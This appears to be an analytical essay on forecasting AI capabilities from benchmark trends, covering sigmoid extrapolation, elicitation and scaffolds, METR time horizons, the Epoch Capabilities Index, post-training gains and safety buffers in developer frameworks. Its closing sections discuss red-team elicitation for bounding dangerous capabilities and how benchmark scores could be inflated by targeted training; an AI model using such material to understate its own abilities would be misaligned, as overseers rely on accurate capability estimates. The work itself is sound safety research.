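Here σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, and a and b are numbers to estimate from the data. The forecaster can use the release date, the logarithm of training compute or a general index of capability as x. Plotting the log-odds, log(score/(1 − score)), against x turns the curve into a straight line. Suppose the best score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, which raises the log-odds from −1.39 to 0. A second year at the same pace brings the log-odds to 1.39, or a score of 80%. A third year brings the score to 94%, whereas a straight line through the raw scores would reach 110%.

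Release dates are public, but extending a trend in ability over time means assuming that developers will keep improving their models at the same pace. Compute is more directly connected to ability, but the developers of most leading models no longer publish it. An index that combines many tests depends less on a model's preparation for any one of them, but the forecaster has to predict the index first.

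### How uneven preparation distorts a trend

Suppose a tester scores three successive models on the same test, both zero-shot and with the same coaching, and extends each set of scores with a straight line. These numbers are invented.

| Model | Zero-shot score (%) | Coached score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Second | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Third | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| Forecast for the fourth | 81 | 70 | |

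The zero-shot score rose by 47 points and the coached score by only 20. The gap between them shrank by 27 points because developers prepared each model better than the last. Only 3 points of that gap remain, so better preparation can't add much more to the zero-shot score. If the coached forecast is right and coaching doesn't lower the score, the fourth model's zero-shot score can't exceed 70%. The two forecasts still disagree when fitted with a sigmoid, which predicts 84% from the zero-shot scores and 69% from the coached ones.

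Mixing coached and uncoached scores is even worse. If the tester had started coaching only with the second model, the scores would be 10%, 50% and 60%, and a straight line fitted to them would predict 90% for the fourth model.

In another invented case, no developer has prepared its model for the task.

| Model | Zero-shot score (%) | Coached score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 20 | 15 |
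| Second | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| Third | 6 | 50 | 44 |
| Forecast for the fourth | 6 | 65 | |

If the fourth developer includes similar tasks in post-training, the zero-shot score could jump to about 60%, which no one could have predicted from the zero-shot trend. If the developer doesn't, 6% is a good forecast for ordinary users, and a forecast of 65% would badly mislead them. Forecasters can use the coached trend to estimate how large a jump is possible, but not when it will happen.

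### Forecasts for agents from early 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting a benchmark score. One-step methods predict it directly from the release date or compute. Two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability, then convert that measure into a score:

capability = c × date + d,

score = σ(e × capability + f).

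The researchers fitted the first equation only to frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model, and the second to all models. They tried two measures of capability, the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena and the main factor behind a model's scores on other benchmarks.

The study tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. It sorted the models into four groups by release date, then predicted the frontier scores in each group from the groups before it.

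| Method | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Date, then main factor | 8.2 |
| Date, then Elo | 9.5 |
| Compute, then main factor | 10.5 |
| Compute directly | 11.9 |
| Date directly | 12.5 |
| Compute, then Elo | 19.7 |

The agent forecasts use the method based on release dates and Elo ratings, because both are public for nearly all leading models. The backtest is weak support for this choice because it included few frontier models, some of its forecasts covered only two months, and none of its six benchmarks tested agents.

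Pimpale and colleagues then ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. They used one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. They based the "low-elicitation" forecast on these scores and added the best results from public leaderboards for the "high-elicitation" forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Even the low-elicitation agents had some coaching, since their prompt included instructions to think step by step, never give up and not ask a user for help.

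| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation, January 2026 | 54% | 55% |
| High elicitation, January 2026 | 87% | 66% |
| Low elicitation reaches 90% | January 2028 | June 2027 |
| High elicitation reaches 90% | March 2026 | December 2026 |

The low and high forecasts reach 90% almost two years apart on SWE-bench Verified but only six months apart on Cybench. The researchers think this is because people had put far less effort into eliciting Cybench performance. The gap between a low and a high forecast therefore partly depends on how much effort people have already put into improving results on that benchmark.

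The high-elicitation forecast shares the problem of the mixed series above. Nearly every point on it comes from a different scaffold, so part of its slope may reflect better scaffolds. That is acceptable for predicting the top of the leaderboard, as long as scaffolds keep improving at the same rate.

#### What has happened since

In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best SWE-bench score at about 75%. A straight line in log-odds from 62% at the end of 2024 to the high-elicitation forecast of 87% in January 2026 gives about 79% for August, so progress was slightly behind the forecast. The forecast was closer than the *AI 2027* scenario, which according to the same comment required 85% by the end of August.

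The low-elicitation forecast was probably too low. Interpolating between its values for 2026 and 2028 gives about 72% for October 2026. In a paper from that month, Qin, Huang and colleagues list 74.0% for the post-trained version of MiMo-V2.5 with a standard scaffold, and open models like this one usually trail the best closed ones. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too conservative because they left out the new reasoning models, which use much more computation per answer.

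They also predicted that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine learning research engineering, around December 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This roughly fits the prediction, but it would have been hard to prove wrong because its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

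### A boundary of attainable scores

A forecaster who can't coach hundreds of models can instead use the best scores that other people have achieved. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 7,000 post-trained models, nearly all of them open. Many of the models share a base model and differ only in their post-training. For each level of pretraining compute C, the researchers estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. They described this boundary as

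q = y₀ + L · σ(a + β log C),

where y₀ is the lowest possible value, y₀ + L is the highest, and β can't be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary. In the fitting procedure, a model above the curve counts 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best results.

The boundary can stand in for good elicitation because many developers post-train the same base models, and the most successful have presumably prepared them well for the test. A badly prepared version lowers an average but hardly affects the boundary. Leaving out the top 2% gives some protection against flukes and leaked answers. However, the boundary reflects only what people have tried, so it will be too low for a task if nobody has trained models for it. The leaderboard also tests every model in the same way, so the boundary includes the benefits of post-training but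 not of better prompts or scaffolds.

At 10²⁴ operations of compute, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA. To test whether the boundary holds for later models, Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted it to models from one period, usually three months, and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models exceeded it. The result was similar for another 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026, and most of the exceptions were again on MATH.

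The sigmoid's accuracy between periods is limited evidence about the next generation of models. The checks covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they did not test forecasts for models larger than earlier ones. A flat line that ignored compute also did fairly well, with an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid.

The comparison with base models supports forecasting from the scores of well-prepared models. Base models trained with more compute quite often scored lower than those trained with less, while the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. Giving every model the same fine-tuning had a similar effect in the train-before-test experiments. Base models scored close to the best post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below them on MATH and IFEval.

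Better post-training can also move the boundary. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecaster who knew the early MATH boundary exactly would still have greatly underestimated the scores that later models of that size could reach.

### METR's time horizons

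METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures agents on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. For each agent, METR fits a curve of the form

chance of success = σ(s(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a human expert needs, s is the steepness and h is the agent's time horizon at 50% reliability. METR then fits a straight line to log h against release date, which is the same as assuming that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In March 2025, this fitted the data much better than steady linear growth or a hyperbola.

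The doubling time depends on which models and tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The last column of the table below extends each new trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Predicted horizon, late 2026 (hours) |
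|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 | 19 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 37 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 93 |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. The first row hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27 hours fall between the first two predictions, but the change of tasks prevents an exact comparison. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar forecast, made in January 2026 for the end of that year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Less than two months later, after METR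 estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks at the time. The November figure suggests that Cotra's forecast may have been fairly good.

#### How constant the elicitation is

METR tries to give every model enough help, which is closer to equal effort than to identical conditions. It follows much the same routine as in its testing guidelines, choosing a scaffold for each model, then runs the main test six times per task and checks whether the model had enough tokens. According to a note by METR (2026), Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million, while METR's 2024 test of GPT-4 allowed 500,000.

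Weak elicitation affects the slope only if its effect changes over time. If METR's tests bring out a fraction m of every model's true horizon, then

log(mh) = log m + log h,

and the whole line shifts down without changing its slope. Suppose instead that elicitation improves. A true doubling time of 196 days gives 3.7 doublings in two years. If the newest model's help is good enough to double its measured horizon relative to the oldest model's, the tester will see 4.7 doublings and estimate a doubling time of 155 days.

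The known effects of scaffolds on recent models are smaller than that. When METR moved to new evaluation software, which also changed its scaffolds, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Both models did significantly better with the old software. Three Claude models showed no significant difference, and on the new tasks the software made little difference to any of the three models tested.

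METR found no clear advantage from using the coding products Claude Code and Codex instead of its own scaffolds. When it resampled the results many times, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens barely changed its preliminary horizon. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, published after the comparison, argues that much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from these products, which METR doesn't use in its tests. METR points out that people mostly use them interactively and check the work as they go, so the products may help programmers more than they help an unsupervised agent.

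#### Whether each doubling is equally hard

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so a graph cannot show whether one improvement is bigger than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

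Frontier models crossed most of this easy stretch between GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with about an hour. Each later doubling probably required more improvement, yet the doublings came faster. The recent steepening of the trend may therefore understate how much progress has accelerated.

The small number of tasks is another weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original test had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the frontier advanced during 2025. A developer whose training data resembled a few of those tasks could have noticeably changed its models' measured horizon.

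The slope of the time horizon trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take on each task, including tasks that nobody completed, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check did not cover uneven elicitation.

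### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, so that forecasters can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Estimated ability rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the method used no information about dates or compute. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agents, knowledge and writing.

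An index like this suits the first step of a two-step forecast because developers can add harder benchmarks as models approach the top score on older ones. But the method is a form of item response theory, which gives each model a single ability and has no term for the help the model received. If newer models are tested with better scaffolds or larger budgets, the index counts the resulting improvement as ability. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the effect of preparation for any one of them, but not of broad preparation in areas such as programming and mathematics, which affects several groups of benchmarks at once.

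Epoch AI found evidence that AI progress had accelerated on three metrics, all focused on programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted with reinforcement learning. Progress did not clearly accelerate on a version of a machine learning benchmark in which models had no external tools, though the short record before reasoning models makes a change hard to detect. The faster trend may therefore not apply to tasks that are hard to grade.

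The index has recently been above its trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, it would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, a level the trend would have reached about half a year later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, although a change in elicitation could also make the index rise faster.

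Converting the index into performance on real work is harder. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons inferred from the index with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the observed ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. A curve fitted to tidy benchmark tasks will overestimate performance on such work, so a forecaster needs to fit the conversion to results from similar work.

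### Whether coached ability becomes the default

One argument for using coached scores, even to predict what models will do without help, is that developers train the next generation to do by default what the current one does only with coaching. Step-by-step reasoning is the best example. In 2022, researchers found that asking for it in the prompt raised scores. Between two and three years later, in 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. The small gain for o3 Mini in the comparison by Aali and colleagues suggests that prompting now adds less to models of this kind.

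The prompted scores predicted the direction of change better than its size. Reinforcement learning taught models to reason at much greater length than they had when prompted, and their mathematics scores jumped, as *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) illustrates.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate that models' time horizon without written reasoning doubles every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's agents, and that the two trends separate after GPT-4. The size of the difference is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 373-day estimate runs from 167 to 691 days and the two studies used different tasks. But a tester who had banned written reasoning to keep conditions constant might have recorded only about half the rate of growth.

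Agent scaffolds provide a rougher estimate of the lag. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed the best public scaffold to score 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified. MiMo-V2.5 scored 74.0% with a standard scaffold, so the lag was at most about two years. It was probably shorter, because stronger models are likely to have passed 62.2% with one earlier. METR also found that Claude Code and Codex don't beat simpler scaffolds, which fits the idea that post-training now provides much of what elaborate scaffolds used to add.

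When both kinds of score are available, a forecaster can measure the lag directly by finding the first model whose coached score reached a later model's zero-shot score. In the first invented case, the third model's zero-shot score of 57% lies between the coached scores of the second and third models, so the lag is less than one generation. In the second case, the third model's zero-shot score of 6% is below the first model's coached score of 20%, so the lag is more than two generations and could be indefinite.

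Some coached abilities take a long time to become the default. METR listed quitting early among common agent failures in 2024, and Fulcrum Research still saw it in Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR also saw GPT-5 in Codex end unsupervised runs by offering to do more "if you want", although no user was there to reply. In chess, OpenAI's newer chat models played worse by default than an older model. Developers may also deliberately keep a coached ability from becoming the default, as when they train models to refuse dangerous requests.

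The claim therefore seems most reliable for methods that help with many valuable tasks and that developers can easily reward in training. It gives forecasters little reason to expect a jump on a niche task that no developer is trying to improve.

### Erdil's objection

Erdil doubts that anyone can predict AI's future abilities well by extrapolating from its present ones. He argues that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence, but not for those it can't do or does very badly. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation, all of which had become central to AI by 2025. Similarly, economists in 2013 expected computers to be most useful for tasks that a programmer could specify completely, but deep learning soon proved them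 wrong.

For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil starts from the human brain. It performs an estimated 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life. Evolution found the brain's way of learning with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit set by thermodynamics. Erdil estimates that AI developers had already spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, and assumes that the amount needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude from there to 10⁴⁵. If total spending grows 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, it will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude. That gives a chance of human-level AI of

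3/19 to 3/15, or about 16–20%.

Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and it can't predict the next model's score on a particular test. Erdil's warning also concerns forecasts more than a few years ahead, whereas new generations of models now arrive within months. For example, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over such short periods, Erdil's argument is compatible with extrapolating on any task where models have reached minimal competence.

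Coaching can show that models have reached that level earlier than a zero-shot test would. In the second invented case, the third model scores only 6% zero-shot, which makes the task look almost impossible for it, but its coached score of 50% gives the forecaster a trend to extend. If even well-coached models fail completely, the forecaster has no such trend and must rely on much broader estimates such as Erdil's.

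## Allowing for gains from better post-training after the forecast

Even an accurate forecast of a model's score at release goes out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use and train the same model. Step-by-step prompting, for instance, raised the scores of existing models. A forecast that covers the months after release, or that helps decide whether a release is safe, therefore needs to allow for techniques nobody has invented yet.

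### Converting a gain into training compute

Points gained on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert them into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. If a model took compute C to train, and an unimproved model would need compute C′ to match the improved one, then

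compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

The simplest way to express a technique's gain as training compute is to compare a small model that has the technique with a larger one that doesn't. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so tools helped more on those tests than a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute.

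This method gives only a lower bound. If the improved model scores somewhere between two unimproved ones, a forecaster can interpolate:

gain = r^(g/d).

Here r is the ratio of the two models' training compute, d is the difference between their scores and g is the number of points the technique adds to the smaller one. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, do this for majority voting over repeated answers. Google's PaLM took about 7 times as much compute as its LaMDA and scored 39.4 points higher on GSM8K. Majority voting raised LaMDA's score by 10.6 points, so its compute-equivalent gain was

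7^(10.6/39.4) = 1.7.

The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on how much extra compute helps with the task. If PaLM had led by only 5 points, the same 10.6 points would have counted as a gain of 62. A huge gain can therefore mean that the technique is powerful, or just that extra compute helps little with the task. Lifland and colleagues came to regard this as a serious flaw, and recommend forecasting scores directly, especially over long periods.

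The gain can also change with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments on an older advance, the switch from LSTM networks to the Transformer design that language models now use. The switch improved models trained with 10¹⁵ operations as much as using about 6 times the compute would have, and for models trained with 10¹⁷ operations the figure was 28 times. If post-training techniques behave similarly, the gain measured on a small model is a poor guide to the gain on a large model.

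### The picture in 2023

Davidson and colleagues used published results to calculate the gains from techniques that were current in December 2023. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 5 would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Computation per answer |
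|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5–50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
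| Instruction tuning and human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 for following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The last row shows how narrow such gains can be. More pretraining compute tends to help with almost everything, so a technique with a gain of 20 on one test is rarely as useful as 20 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure, but they think the figures are informative as a group.

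Some of the gains probably also look too large because the models were undertrained. Lifland and colleagues point out that step-by-step reasoning was worth more than 9 in the original experiments but only about 1.5 on several tasks in a later study with better-trained models.

### Why the gains do not multiply

Two techniques worth 10 each are usually worth less than 100 together, because they often correct the same mistakes. Suppose a calculator fixes 20 of a model's wrong answers on a 100-question test, and majority voting also fixes 20, but 15 of them are the same ones. Together they fix 25. If ten times the training compute would add 20 points, each technique has a gain of 10, and the combination has a gain of

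10^(25/20) = 18.

Cost is another limit. Choosing among 100 answers and running an agent that uses 80 times as much computation could together multiply the cost of a task by 8,000.

Lifland and colleagues allow for overlap by shrinking the smaller gain with an exponent. They start with 26 for worked examples and 3 for step-by-step reasoning, guess an exponent of 0.5, and get 26 × 3^0.5 = 45 instead of 78. To combine five categories of technique, they put the gains in order from the largest, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and calculate

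total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴),

with M = 0.6. Their latest estimates are 169 for training data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. The formula turns these into a total of about 45,000, while simple multiplication would give 860 million. The choice of M matters enormously, since 0.3 gives about 1,200 and 0.8 gives 2.4 million, and Lifland and colleagues consider both values defensible.

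They fit a line to the totals over time and estimate that new techniques multiply a model's effective compute by about 10 a year, or by anything from 4 to 40 with other values of M. They say the work contains "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work" and ask readers not to take the number too seriously. The figure may be too high because the techniques used more and more computation over the period, or too low because the list of techniques is incomplete. Growth at this rate also can't continue forever for one model, since no technique is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

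There is little evidence on combined gains, and it is mixed. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts from different documents, a scaffold called ReAct was worth about 4 times the compute and a more elaborate one called LATS about 400 times. Together they were worth about 1,850 times, slightly more than the product of the two, although Lifland and colleagues had expected them to overlap. But *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, from May 2025, guesses that all algorithmic progress, including reinforcement learning, was worth only about 4.5 times the compute per year on useful tasks. If so, 10 times a year from post-training techniques alone looks too high.

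### Gains that need no new model

More recent work focuses less on compute-equivalents and more on where the gains come from. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides gains that don't depend on a better base model into three kinds. Inference gains come from more computation per answer. Systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gains come from resources the developer's testers don't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

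Gains from extra inference computation are the easiest to forecast because they often follow a regular curve. On AIME, the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from roughly 20% to 50% with a tenfold increase in computation per answer, and to 80% with another. Each increase multiplied the odds of success by about four. A forecaster who expects users to use ten times as much computation per task can extend a curve like this, as long as the task is similar.

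The gain from a larger token budget varies a great deal between tasks. UK AISI's cyber agents were still improving at 100 million tokens, but raising Opus 4.5's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon in METR's test. It is therefore much better to measure a model at three or four budgets than to assume its gains will match those on another benchmark. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the forecast needs an allowance for more inference spending, even if nobody develops new techniques.

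More computation can also make up for a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched o3-mini at its high reasoning setting by repeatedly combining its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Systems gains are harder to extrapolate because they depend on someone having a good idea. Asset gains are the hardest, since outsiders can't measure the starting point. Goemans and colleagues also expect problems with models that keep learning after release, because the model in use would no longer be the one that was tested.

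### How much post-training has added since 2023

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models, which lets readers see how much scores rose when pretraining did not improve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, presents the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

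| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. That is about a year and a half of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The three Claude models gained 10.5 points in eight months at constant loss.

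GPT-4.5 allows a very rough conversion. According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, it added a factor of ten to the scale of pretraining. If that is also roughly its ratio to GPT-4o, ten times the compute bought 10 points, and the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 have a compute-equivalent gain of about

10^(22/10) = 160.

OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 had post-training of its own, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The estimate is still much larger than most single entries in the 2023 survey. But the gain also cost far more, because developers now use reinforcement learning on a large scale. The survey's typical cost of under 1% no longer applies. OpenAI's graphs for o1 suggest that returns diminish quickly. o1's AIME score rose only about half as fast with more reinforcement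 learning as with more computation per answer, so going from 20% to 80% would have taken about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Companies also get these gains at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A forecaster who used one trend line for the whole industry would have missed the timing at both companies.

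Progress from pretraining has since sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to contribute again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of its own code, so part of the pattern could be an artefact of the measurement.

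*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives another reason not to treat training compute as a fixed measure of capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Algorithmic progress includes better pretraining as well as better post-training, so this isn't an estimate of how much an existing model will improve later. But it does mean that five times the compute yields different capabilities each year. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training, and a reply in the thread points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

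### Turning an estimate into a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Its size should depend on how fast techniques improve and the time until the next test.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete half of a set of tasks, and each tenfold increase in effective compute quadruples its odds of success. The table shows the score at which protections should begin, using the range of growth rates from Lifland and colleagues.

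| Time until the next test | Techniques worth 4 times a year | 10 times a year | 40 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| One year | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Three years | 8% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

With a test every six months, the buffer is usable even though nobody knows the growth rate well. A three-year buffer is nearly useless, because almost any model that can do one of the tasks would exceed the threshold. The calculation also ignores diminishing returns, which makes the three-year buffer stricter than it should be. But a developer that publishes its weights can't shorten the period by testing more often, because it can't withdraw the weights after a bad result.

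A safety limit can leave no buffer for gains from post-training if it is set on the wrong quantity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Each company would agree not to cross certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replies that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. As 机器之心 explains, a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after post-training, as well as outside evaluators with access similar to employees'.

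Laws that set thresholds by training compute have a similar problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for large developers at 10²⁶ operations, which most of 2026's Claude models did not reach. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵.

### What the frameworks ask for

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing models partly by citing upper bounds on their risk, and that benchmarks are ceasing to provide such bounds. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score can't show that it lacks a dangerous ability. According to Goemans and colleagues, all three companies' frameworks focus on assessing and reducing risks before release, when later gains are still unknown.

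Anthropic has changed its approach the most visibly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, from 2023, tied required protections to levels of capability. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for external review. Anthropic can revise its estimate of later gains in these reports as methods improve, whereas a fixed threshold needs the right allowance from the start, but reports leave more to the company's judgement.

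The EU's code of practice is more explicit about elicitation. It requires testers to match the skills of likely misusers, and developers to keep monitoring models after release. Goemans and colleagues would go further and have developers watch agent leaderboards, code repositories and new papers for techniques that raise dangerous abilities, then retest models already released. They also suggest asking what someone with given resources could get from a model within a given time, which is easier to answer than what the model could ever do.

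### When a test can bound the risk

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer explains why retesting is necessary. A developer can bound the harm people might do with a model by having a red team, a group that plays the attackers, try to do the same thing. If the red team has more skill and resources than any likely attacker, its best result should be at least as dangerous as the attacker's. For example, a hundred full-time contractors can plausibly stand in for lone terrorists.

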